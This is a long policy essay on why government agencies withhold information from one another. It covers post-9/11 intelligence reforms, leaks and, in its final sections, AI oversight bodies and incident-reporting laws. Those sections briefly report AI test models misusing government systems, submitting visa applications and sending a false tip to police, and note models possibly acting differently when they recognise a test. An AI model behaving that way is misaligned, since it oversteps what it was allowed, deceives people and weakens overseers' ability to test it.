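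Single-purpose bodies, such as water districts, were less likely to join than general governments such as cities. Bodies with a rigid, risk-averse culture were also less likely to join, as were those whose water users were concentrated in one group. An and Tang measured concentration by squaring each of four groups' shares (farms, households and towns, industry, and others) and adding the squares. Four equal groups give 0.25, while a district where farms make up 70% and the others 10% each scores 0.52. Such a district has to answer to one powerful constituency if a joint decision goes against that group.

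Leadership and earlier trust and collaboration did not explain who joined, though they usually help to explain voluntary cooperation. An and Tang conclude that concern for autonomy and turf outweighed these factors. This is among the better evidence for the incentive account, because the outcome is a real decision and whether a body has one purpose or many is documented. It also suggests that trust may matter less once a state orders agencies to cooperate and sets a deadline.

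The study, however, is about giving up control, not about sharing information. A district that would never let its neighbours set its pumping limits might be willing to send them its well measurements. With 107 cases, the study could also have missed a modest effect of trust. The managers described their agencies' culture and past relationships after the choice, when they may have wanted to justify it. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of ordinary requests for records that counts refusals and separately measures the rivalry between the agencies.

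### What official inquiries can and cannot show

Inquiries have an advantage over surveys because they can often demand emails and question witnesses. Without those powers, hardly anyone would know what OTS officials wrote about the FDIC. But governments order inquiries after disasters, so inquiries can miss cases where agencies withhold information and nothing goes wrong.

Suppose agencies face 1,000 serious risks and withhold information in 600 of them, and that withholding doubles the chance of disaster from 1% to 2%. There would then be 12 disasters where agencies withheld information and 4 where they shared it. Inquiries would find withholding in 12 of the 16 disasters, or 75%, but perfect sharing would have prevented only 6. If withholding made no difference, inquiries would still find it in 6 of 10 disasters.

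Garicano and Rayo recognise the same difficulty in their own cases. They warn that hindsight can make bad luck look like a predictable failure, that failed organisations may differ from others in many ways, and that researchers can pick cases that suit their views. They therefore treat their cases as parables rather than direct evidence of cause. Surveys of successful projects probably understate withholding, while inquiries into disasters probably overstate its importance.

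### The financial crisis and the pandemic

In January 2011, the six-member majority of the American Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the crisis avoidable and blamed failures of regulation, reckless risk-taking, heavy borrowing and a lack of transparency, among other things. Its main examples included the Federal Reserve's failure to use its power to set prudent standards for mortgage lending, and the market in privately traded derivatives. Congress had largely exempted that market from oversight in 2000, so regulators had little data to share. Three dissenting members put more weight on an international credit bubble, and a fourth blamed American housing policy. Neither the majority nor the dissenters treated withholding between agencies as a principal cause.

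Britain's official inquiry into the pandemic has so far mostly criticised planning and decisions. In July 2024 it found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza. In November 2025 it judged the four governments' response "too little, too late" (NEN, *COVID verdict*). Its report on healthcare found that the health systems were under-prepared and already stretched beyond capacity, according to the Homecare Association's summary (2026). Its report on procurement, covered in the Irish Times' *UK wasted €11bn on defective or unused PPE during pandemic* (2026), also criticised the fast-tracking of offers from ministers' contacts. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Care Sector (Module 6) Report*, published in October 2026, found that social care had been an "afterthought" at the start of the pandemic, according to Marsden's *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care*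 (2026).

None of these headline findings concerns one agency withholding information from another, though withholding may have contributed to some of the problems they describe. For example, local governments reportedly struggled to get timely data on outbreaks in 2020. But in March of that year Britain was testing few people outside hospitals, so no agency knew how many people were infected.

The judgements below rest on a simple question: how different would the outcome probably have been if the holder had shared what it knew?

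| Failure | Part played by withholding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The 2008 crisis as a whole | Minor | Regulators left powers unused and lacked data on some markets |
| Lehman's bankruptcy | Contributed to poor preparation, probably not to the failure | Officials already knew that the bank might not survive a run |
| Washington Mutual's failure | Contributing at most | OTS could see the loan files and still rated the bank sound |
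| Britain's late response to COVID-19 | No sign that it was a main cause | The inquiry's main criticisms concern planning and decisions |
| Errors in American vaccination counts | Probably contributing | Some states sent no names, but the population figures were also flawed |
| UK Biobank's wait for GP records | Main cause | The records existed, the consent was valid, and practices released them when ordered to |

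Withholding seems to matter most when a task depends on a specific record that one body holds. Without full GP records, researchers using UK Biobank's data knew much less about illnesses that family doctors treat themselves, and the Cole investigators had little reason to look for Mihdhar in the United States until they learned that he had entered the country. In a financial crisis or a pandemic, many other things have to go wrong as well, and agencies that share freely can still make bad decisions. Even in UK Biobank's case, self-interest was only part of the reason, since many practices seem to have held back because they did not have time to check the request.

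## What the need-to-share policy changed after 2001

After September 2001, Congress and President George W. Bush ordered American intelligence agencies several times to share more information. Most of these orders did so without protecting the agencies that complied. English GP practices had such protection when ministers issued notices ordering them to release their patients' records to UK Biobank, and they released the records.

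### The laws and orders of 2002 to 2005

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 stated that agencies "shall" share homeland security information. It also gave the new Secretary of Homeland Security access to everything federal agencies held on terrorist threats. Sales wrote in 2010 that the department had rarely, if ever, used this power, mostly because a newer body, the National Counterterrorism Center, had taken over pooling such information.

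President George W. Bush created the National Counterterrorism Center by executive order on 27 August 2004, a month after the 9/11 Commission reported. Agencies were to send their intelligence on terrorism to the center, which would store it centrally and have its analysts combine it. A second order, signed the same day, was designed around a network instead and required agencies to give terrorism information directly to one another.

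The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004 gave the center a basis in law and created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the intelligence agencies and advise the president. It also established the Information Sharing Environment, which it defined as "an approach" to sharing terrorism information. In practice, this meant common standards, connected databases and agreed rules on access, with a program manager to oversee them.

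In December 2005 President Bush issued guidelines for the Information Sharing Environment. Agency heads had to measure how well their agencies shared information, report each year on the remaining barriers, and include sharing in the relevant employees' annual appraisals.

| Measure | What it required | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security Act, 2002 | Share homeland security information | None specified |
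| Executive orders, August 2004 | Give terrorism information to the center and to other agencies | The second order called for incentives but named none |
| Intelligence Reform Act, 2004 | Build the Information Sharing Environment | The Act called for "affirmative incentives" but named none |
| Guidelines, December 2005 | Measure sharing and hold managers accountable | Part of the annual appraisal |

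Sales's main criticism, based on the last column, is that most of these measures ordered or permitted sharing without changing what agencies gained from it. He thought the guidelines were perhaps the most promising measure, because an appraisal gives an official a personal reason to share.

Appraisals might encourage sharing even if they only slightly raised an official's chance of getting credit. In the earlier worked example, the official would share if appraisals raised that chance from 1% to more than 5%. However, the manager who writes the appraisal works for the agency that holds the information, and may not want to reward someone for helping a rival agency.

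The new policy also left room for originator control. A working group of agencies concluded that an agency negotiating with a foreign government could accept limits on sharing that government's information with other American agencies. Some limits are unavoidable, since a foreign service may otherwise supply nothing. But the group set no criteria for acceptable limits, so each agency could decide for itself. Sales describes the result as a pact in which agencies agreed not to demand one another's foreign-supplied material.

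### Rewarding analysts whose work others cite

In a short essay on the 2009 Christmas Day plot, Sales proposed stronger incentives for sharing. Agencies would give cash, promotions and good assignments to officials who shared routinely, and would demote or even fire those who continued to withhold information. He also wanted to judge analysts partly by how often others cited their reports, as universities judge professors. This would give analysts a reason to circulate their reports, since analysts elsewhere cannot cite a report they do not know about.

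Citation counts would be a better way to reward general assessments than specific leads. A report from a very sensitive source should have few readers, however valuable it is, so it would earn few citations. Analysts could also inflate their counts by agreeing to cite one another. And the reward might go to the wrong person. The FBI agent who drafted the report on Khaled al Mihdhar's visa already wanted to share it, while the deputy chief who had to approve its release would have earned no citations for doing so.

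In *Share and Share Alike*, Sales also considers a regulator that could fine agencies for refusing to share, and a formal proceeding in which one agency could challenge another's refusal. Both would put pressure on the official who decides whether to share, but neither would help an agency that did not know the record existed.

Laboratory evidence gives some support for changing the rewards. In an experiment by Berg and colleagues, players who each held two pieces of information passed on an average of 1.62 when both shared a bonus for any success, and 1.28 when only the first to succeed won a bonus. The shared bonus seems to have worked partly through punishment, since players under it shared much less after a partner passed them something false, while players competing for the bonus hardly reacted. Players who started under the shared bonus also tended to share more under it than those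 who had competed first. Berg and colleagues interpret this difference cautiously, but it suggests that new rewards may work slowly in agencies with a long history of rivalry.

### Evidence on results

Early assessments of the policy were mostly unfavorable. Sales cites a presidential commission that found only minor advances by 2005. In a 2009 report that Sales also cites, the Markle Foundation, which had helped design the policy, found that old habits persisted. That same year, the New York Times reported that the intelligence director's own inspector general had found "few, if any, consequences for failure to collaborate", more than three years after the guidelines had required agencies to hold their staff accountable.

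The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the sharing of terrorism-related information on its high-risk list in January 2005. The list covers government activities that are especially vulnerable to waste or mismanagement, or that need major reform. GAO was concerned that the government still had no reliable way to get timely, useful information about terrorism to everyone who needed it, including state and local officials and private companies. In 2006 it found that agencies had no common rules for most kinds of sensitive but unclassified information, and more than half of the agencies reported difficulty sharing it.

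GAO removed the subject from the list in February 2017, after judging that the programme manager and the main agencies had met its five criteria: committed leaders, enough staff and money, a plan, a way to monitor progress, and demonstrated results. It said it would continue to watch the area. The decision is good evidence that the government had built a working system for sharing, but weaker evidence about incentives, because four of the five criteria concern management and an official can still withhold a valuable record in a well-managed system. A count of refusals before and after the reforms would be a better test, but I have found none.

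### The Christmas Day plot

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it descended towards Detroit, but the bomb failed to explode properly. In November his father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria that he might have fallen in with extremists in Yemen. The embassy passed the warning on, and it reached the National Counterterrorism Center. American intelligence agencies also had fragmentary information about a plot by al Qaeda's branch in Yemen and about a Nigerian. Nobody connected all this information in time, and Abdulmutallab was not on the no-fly list.

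The White House (2010) blamed analysts' failure to "identify, correlate, and fuse" the fragments of information the government already had. At the White House's *Press Briefing on Security Review*, an official said that agencies had sometimes refused one another information before September 2001, but that this time the analysts had what they needed. According to Nextgov's *Analysis, not info sharing, blamed for intell failure* (2010), the analysts had not searched all the databases available to them.

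Sales described Abdulmutallab's plot as a failure to share information, arguing that the clues should have circulated widely. His example is that the FBI apparently decided to charge Abdulmutallab without first consulting the Director of National Intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Counterterrorism Center. The decision may show the FBI protecting its turf, but it came after the attack, so it cannot explain why nobody stopped him.

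ABC News' *Obama Releases Security Review of Attempted Bombing* provides better evidence for his view. It reports that the CIA did not send its intelligence on Abdulmutallab to the center urgently. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure. Most concerned searching, analysis and watchlists, but the committee also found that the CIA did not distribute some key reporting until after the attack, and that FBI analysts could not open all the relevant reports.

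Agencies therefore missed the plot mainly because they failed to connect information, though some of it was also shared late. If the CIA could have sent its reporting sooner, the delay counts as withholding, but nothing suggests that anyone delayed on purpose. The White House had an interest in defending the sharing policy, but its explanation did not make the administration look good, and John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said publicly that he had let the president down.

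In 2001, an FBI agent asked to join the search for Mihdhar and was refused. There is no known equivalent in 2009, which is probably the best sign that the reforms achieved something. But wider access created a different problem, because when several agencies can see the same warning, each may assume that another will follow it up.

### Leaks and new limits on access

Wider access also made large leaks easier. After 2001 the State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on a Defense Department network for secret information, so that soldiers and analysts outside the department could search them. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 cables from the network, along with hundreds of thousands of military reports, and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in 2010. The first cable it published came from the embassy in Iceland,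 and an analyst in Iraq had no obvious need to read it.

The State Department responded by cutting the link between its cable database and that network, which also shut out people who had used the cables properly. The Pentagon stopped most of its classified computers from copying files to discs and other removable media, which made theft harder without stopping anyone from reading a cable. The State Department's reaction was understandable, since it had suffered the damage from a leak on another department's network.

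In October 2011 President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which was intended to protect both sharing and security. It required every agency with classified networks to set up a programme to detect insider threats, meaning employees who might misuse their access. It also created a task force to set standards for these programmes, and a committee of senior officials to oversee sharing and security together. Standards issued the following year called for agencies to monitor what staff did on classified networks. The order made access more conditional on monitoring the people who used it, though it did not restore need-to-know as the general rule.

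Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified material, including documents about the war in Ukraine, on the chat platform Discord for more than a year before his arrest in April 2023. His job gave him access to the network, but he did not need to read the intelligence on it. The Air Force's inspector general found that the unit had encouraged its technical staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work, which made the need-to-know rule less clear.

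Teixeira's colleagues had also caught him looking at intelligence and taking notes. According to the inspector general, some deliberately withheld part of what they knew from security officials because they feared the officials would overreact. After the leak, the Pentagon shortened distribution lists, told units to check that people with access still needed it, and tightened control of the rooms where staff read top secret material.

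Both cases suggest that agencies should separate the ability to find out that a record exists from the ability to copy it, or to copy a quarter of a million records. Neither shows that wider access was a mistake overall, because leaks are public, while an attack that an analyst prevented with another agency's report may stay secret.

### The case against sharing everything

Maximal sharing would have drawbacks even if nothing leaked. Sims and Gallucci, writing weeks after the Christmas Day plot, argued that agencies can harm a decision by waiting to assemble a complete picture. They imagine a ticket agent who knows that a passenger's father is worried about him. The agent might ignore that alone, but would act if the son then paid cash and checked no bags. If the father's warning has to go through Washington first, it may arrive after the plane has left. They want embassies to be able to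 flag a name to airlines directly, which would share the information with the person who has to act rather than with every other agency. The risk is that innocent passengers would sometimes suffer because nobody had checked the warning first.

Sharing can also make agencies' errors more alike. Suppose three agencies judge a question independently and each is wrong 20% of the time. A majority of them will be wrong only about 10% of the time. If they all adopt the conclusion of the same draft, they will all be wrong together 20% of the time, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from an informant known as Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile biological weapons laboratories. Doubts about him circulated far less widely. Agencies can reduce this danger by sharing evidence, and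 what they know about its reliability, before they share conclusions.

The risk of a leak rises with the number of people who can read a document. If each reader has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 1% with 1,000 readers and 63% with 100,000, most of whom will have no use for the document.

Wider sharing also reduces privacy. In 2012 the Attorney General let the National Counterterrorism Center keep information on Americans with no known link to terrorism for up to five years instead of 180 days. The longer period gave analysts more time to notice connections like those they had missed in 2009, but nearly all the people in such files are innocent. That same year, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined 13 months of reporting from fusion centers, the state and local offices set up to exchange information with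 Washington. Homeland Security reviewers had cancelled 188 of 610 draft reports, often because the drafts contained nothing useful or might have broken rules protecting Americans' privacy.

The best amount of sharing therefore depends on its drawbacks and on what the recipient lacks. The payoffs in the experiment by Berg and colleagues illustrate this, though they don't show how much real agencies should share. Two players each held two of a database's four entries, and passing on an entry cost $1. Under the shared bonus, each player earned $12 if either worked out the whole database. The table assumes that a player guesses a missing entry correctly half the time.

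| What the players pass on | Chance that at least one succeeds | Joint payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | $10.50 |
| One entry each | 75% | $16 |
| One player passes both entries, the other none | 100% | $22 |
| Both players pass both entries | 100% | $20 |

The players do best when one of them has all the information, and further sharing only lowers their payoffs. This resembles the argument for a central body such as the counterterrorism center. But the players choose at the same time and cannot agree on who should send, so each has some reason to send too much or too little. The payoffs also leave out leaks and information overload, which would count against sharing more widely.

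Berg and colleagues also found that players who started with more entries reconstructed the database less accurately. This looks like evidence of overload, but the experiment's design could explain part of it. In those rounds, the computer drew each player's four entries at random and could draw the same one more than once. By my calculation, at least one entry would have reached neither player about 38% of the time, so the players could not have completed the database even by sharing everything they had.

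### The intelligence director's office in 2025 and 2026

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which the 2004 Act created to coordinate the agencies, has shrunk. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that it had nearly 2,000 employees in February 2025 and about 1,500 by mid-August, when Gabbard, then the director, announced a reorganisation that would leave about 1,300. That is a cut of roughly 35% from February, though ODNI advertised over 40% and, in a fact sheet, nearly 50%.

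The plan dissolved the centers for cyber threats, foreign influence, and weapons proliferation and biosecurity, and moved their work elsewhere in the office. The National Counterterrorism Center remained and took on drug trafficking as well, according to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*. Its director, Joe Kent, resigned in March 2026 over the war with Iran, as News Radio 1410 WDOV reported in *Director Of The National Counterterrorism Center Resigns Over War With Iran* (2026).

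Gabbard stepped down in June 2026, and the acting director, Bill Pulte, made further cuts. A source quoted in CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) said that the affected employees had no tasks or outdated ones. But *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the cuts had also reached staff who coordinated the agencies' work. On 28 July Pulte announced a 30% staff reduction (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

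Staff on loan from other agencies are useful to a coordinating office because they know what their home agencies hold and whom to ask for it. Sending them back could reduce sharing even if no rules changed. Mistrust may also have reduced it. CBS News reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and political opponent of the administration, said the intelligence community was terrified of showing Pulte information. His remark does not establish that any agency refused to share information.

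Critics told NPR that President Donald Trump was dismantling much of what the government had built after September 2001, as Myre (2026) reported in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*. Trump considered the office unnecessary or too big. There is a respectable argument for a smaller office. Richard Posner, the judge who had criticised the 9/11 Commission's diagnosis, warned that sending information up to a central body and down again would delay and garble it. But his warning is a reason for agencies to deal with one another directly, and cutting the coordinator gives them no new reason to do so.

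Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, took over in August 2026 and has reversed part of this. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that he wants the office to return to coordinating the country's 18 intelligence agencies. By early November he was asking some staff to return after his predecessors had sent them back to their home agencies, according to *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026). *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reports that he also became acting national cyber director later that month. Holding both posts may help him settle disputes between intelligence and cyber officials, but it leaves him less time to rebuild the office.

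## AI oversight: secrecy rules and fear of enforcement

Jay Clayton, who is rebuilding the intelligence director's office, also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI that President Trump announced in October 2026. The task force is one of a growing number of AI overseers, meaning public bodies that test, regulate, investigate or gather intelligence on advanced AI systems and their developers. They hold different records and follow different rules about who else may see them. The table lists the main overseers as of December 2026.

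| Overseer | What it holds | What it may pass on | Penalty for wrongful disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing center (CAISSI, until recently CAISI) | Results of tests on AI models, some unreleased | Whatever its agreements with developers and federal law allow | Up to a year in prison, a fine and loss of the job |
| UK AI Security Institute | Results of similar tests | Whatever its agreements allow; it has no statute of its own | Discipline or a lawsuit; prosecution if official secrets law applies |
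| EU AI Office and national authorities | Developers' filings and incident reports | Information for one another, and warnings | None in the AI Act; staff rules and national law apply |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of risk | Incident reports, to state bodies and the federal government | None in the state's AI law |
| New York's new AI office | No incident reports until January 2027 | Nothing yet | Not yet relevant |
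| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents it has subpoenaed | Documents, to law enforcement agencies that promise confidentiality | Up to a year in prison and a fine |

The entries for the EU, California and the FTC come from statutes. Those for the two testing bodies are partly inferred, because the full terms of their agreements with developers are not public.

### Confidentiality and incident reports in the new AI laws

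Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and continuing investigations. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. But Article 78 expressly leaves them free to exchange information with one another and to issue warnings. The strictest rule covers sensitive material about AI systems that police and border agencies use. Before disclosing this material, an authority must consult the authority that supplied it but does not need its consent, which makes the rule a weaker form of originator control.

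The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, while national authorities supervise most products built on them. A national authority may therefore be unable to finish investigating a high-risk product without information about the underlying model. Under Article 75, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the office has 30 days to supply the relevant information. No such deadline applied when the FDIC wanted Washington Mutual's loan files. But the AI Office still decides what is relevant, and the national authority has to know that there is something to ask for.

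The Act has two main rules on reporting incidents. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. This rule has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It gives their providers 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 if someone dies and two if critical infrastructure is disrupted. National authorities must then notify the Commission immediately.

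Under the Act's original timetable, Article 73 applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those rules apply, Article 73 covers few systems.

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office may, but does not have to, forward reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from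 the state's public records law.

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law does not punish a developer simply for having an incident, but it does not prevent a report from being used in a case brought under another law.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives AI developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also investigates and fines banks and insurers. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers who violate it face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

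### What developers have agreed with the testers

The American testing center, part of the Commerce Department, cannot demand access to a model, so it relies on agreements with developers. It signed the first in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

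According to the center's announcement, reproduced in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and a group of national security experts from several agencies regularly gives feedback, so some other agencies do learn what the center finds. The announcement does not mention consumer regulators or state governments.

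A second arrangement began with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure. A limit on use could keep test results from enforcement agencies, but the order left such details to a later framework.

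The administration finished that framework in August. Rozen (2026) noted in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official gave no immediate details of how the government would report results. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers presumably know what they agreed to, but an official at another agency may not know whether a request for test results could succeed.

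The order also created a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this combination of roles because no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the NSA's work. The test results seem likely to be classified too, though this is not documented. If they are, most consumer protection lawyers and state emergency planners could not legally read them.

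If the testing center published its findings, other agencies could learn of them without asking, but it has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the center's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing either.

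### Whether firms tell testers more than they tell regulators

Government bodies may have to agree to keep information secret to get it from AI developers. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose that developers report "precursory capabilities" to AI safety institutes, such as the American and British testing bodies, as soon as internal tests reveal them. These capabilities are early signs that a model is approaching a dangerous ability. Pistillo and Stix found that developers often shared such information only on release or later. OpenAI, for example, published its safety report on GPT-4o almost three months after releasing the model.

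One argument for choosing such an institute is that it cannot fine anyone. A developer that fears a penalty may hide a worrying result from a regulator but show it to a tester who can help fix the problem. Bank supervisors make a similar argument about candour, but it is stronger here in one respect, because a supervisor can inspect a bank that tells it nothing, while the testing center needs the developer's agreement to see an unreleased model or one without safeguards. Without that agreement, the center can only examine released models as any customer could.

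How much this matters depends on what a developer loses by staying silent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a report would cost a developer $50 million if it led to enforcement, and that an unreported incident has a 50% chance of coming to light, in which case the developer would pay the maximum fine. A developer that skips voluntary testing pays no fine but loses help from the testers worth $1 million. The developer will report if the chance of enforcement is below the figure in the last column.

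| Where the developer would report | Maximum fine for silence | Expected loss from silence | Highest acceptable chance of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing center | None | $1 million in lost help | 2% |
| California | $1 million | $0.5 million | 1% |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | 3% |
| EU AI Office, if the developer's annual revenue is $20 billion | $600 million | $300 million | Any |

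The European figure is so high because the Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. A developer facing a fine that large should report even to the body that can punish it. The American fines are too small to outweigh much fear of enforcement, at least if developers think only about money. But one incident might involve several violations, and a developer caught hiding it would also lose customers' trust.

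Large fines cannot fully replace voluntary disclosure, because they apply only to what the law requires developers to report. If an engineer suspects that a model behaved differently because it recognised a test, that suspicion is not an incident under any of these laws, but a tester would want to hear about it. The promise not to take enforcement action is most useful for this kind of information.

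Developers can face consequences other than fines. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model that showed advanced hacking abilities, but it does not say how officials learned of those abilities. A developer could still conclude that giving an agency evidence of a powerful model might delay a product, even if that agency had no authority over the product.

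### The October 2026 subpoenas

The FTC protects consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. CBS News confirmed the subpoenas with the agency and reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the investigation began that summer. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

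The subpoenas have not been published, so it is not known whether they mention government test results. A request for documents about safeguards could easily cover a report from the testing center on how it got past them. The FTC could then obtain the developer's copy without the center's cooperation. The center also appears to have nothing like the bank supervisors' examination privilege.

This weakens the promise that a developer can speak to testers without fear. If the FTC can demand the developer's internal records anyway, hiding a problem from the testers does little to protect the developer, and it is safer not to create a record at all. The developer might run fewer tests, discuss the results by telephone, or ask the testers not to put their findings in writing. I infer these responses from the incentives, and there is no public evidence that either company has done any of them. They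 would be worse than hiding problems from the testers, because the developer's own engineers would know less too.

In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company that honours it will produce more written findings about its own weaknesses, and an investigator can demand those findings.

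Consumer protection law also gives developers an incentive to be honest. A company takes a greater legal risk if it advertises a model as safe while holding test results that suggest otherwise. It can reduce that risk by telling customers about the problem or fixing it. The FTC requested marketing materials alongside safety documents, so it may want to compare the two, though it has not said so.

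The FTC also plans to send demands to other AI organisations that it has not named. If these include private firms that test models for developers, those firms will have to consider whether their notes might become evidence against a client. Developers may then prefer government testers, or testers who keep few notes.

Disclosures earlier that month are some evidence against the idea that enforcement silences developers. In late September Anthropic discovered that its models had misused government and other systems. On 8 October it told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. The next day it informed the Super Intelligence Force and published a report, which also confirmed that a model had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo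 and Fried, 2026) adds that AI companies had published more such accounts over the previous several weeks. By then the FTC had said it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI.

These incidents may not be typical, because the State Department had the applications on file, the police had the tip, and they might have traced these records to Anthropic. Agencies would have no such records of a dangerous ability that appears only in a laboratory. Public disclosures may therefore keep rising while firms tell testers less about what happens inside their companies.

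The Super Intelligence Force responded in a statement that notification was "not optional". It told companies to report incidents immediately and cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, but the statement specified no penalties and offered no protection in return. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the force's leaders, so a developer that reports to the force is reporting to the head of an agency that may be investigating it. The statement set no limits on the use of reports in enforcement cases, whereas the SEC and the Federal Reserve agreed in writing in 2008 how far one could use the other's information in such cases.

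The testers may also be losing some independence from the rest of the government. Officials at the testing center have had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). A developer can no longer assume that test results stay with the people who ran the tests, though this does not mean that the results go to the FTC.

### Whether test results can legally reach an enforcer

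A test result can reveal a company's secrets, such as how a developer's safeguards work and how to defeat them. The Trade Secrets Act therefore requires a testing center employee to have a legal basis for sending such a result to the FTC.

Section 8 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the statute that created the FTC, requires government departments to give the FTC information about a company when the FTC asks and the president directs them to. Such a transfer would therefore appear to be authorised by law, but there is no public sign that President Trump has given that direction for test results.

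Without that instruction, the center's authority to share the result is less clear. Its lawyers might find authority in the center's agreements or in the Commerce Department's general powers, or they might find none. Even a small chance of prosecution could lead an employee to withhold the result, as in the earlier example of an official weighing penalties.

The agreements could be another barrier. If the center has promised to use results only to improve security, sending them to the FTC would break that promise. A presidential order under section 8 would probably override the promise, but developers would then have good reason to doubt the center's later promises.

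### A hypothetical finding

Suppose the testing center examines an unreleased model with its safeguards removed and finds that the model can take control of the software that runs many water utilities. The testers also find that the safeguards fail half the time when switched on. The developer already sells an older model with the same safeguards and advertises them as reliable. The FTC would want to know about the advertising, and California's Office of Emergency Services would want to prepare the state's water utilities.

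| Route | Is it open? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Testing center to FTC | Yes, if the FTC asks and the president directs it; otherwise uncertain | Statute for the first part, inference for the second |
| Testing center to California | Probably only with the developer's consent, or through a federal agency that warns states | Inference |
| Developer to California, as an incident | Not required | Statute |
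| Developer to FTC | Required if a valid subpoena covers it | Statute |
| FTC to California's emergency office | Doubtful, because the office is not a law enforcement agency | Inference from the statute |
| California's emergency office to FTC | Allowed for incident reports, but there is none | Statute |

The developer does not have to report the finding to California as an incident because nobody has been hurt and nothing has gone wrong outside a test. SB 53 requires a summary of catastrophic risks when a developer releases a new model, so the emergency office might learn something at that point, but anyone who could get past the safeguards could by then use the model to attack a utility.

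If the FTC obtained the finding through a subpoena, it could share the finding with California's attorney general, whose office enforces the law. The attorney general would first have to certify that the state would keep the finding confidential and use it only for law enforcement. Warning a water utility is hard to describe as law enforcement, so the attorney general might not be able to pass the finding on to the utility.

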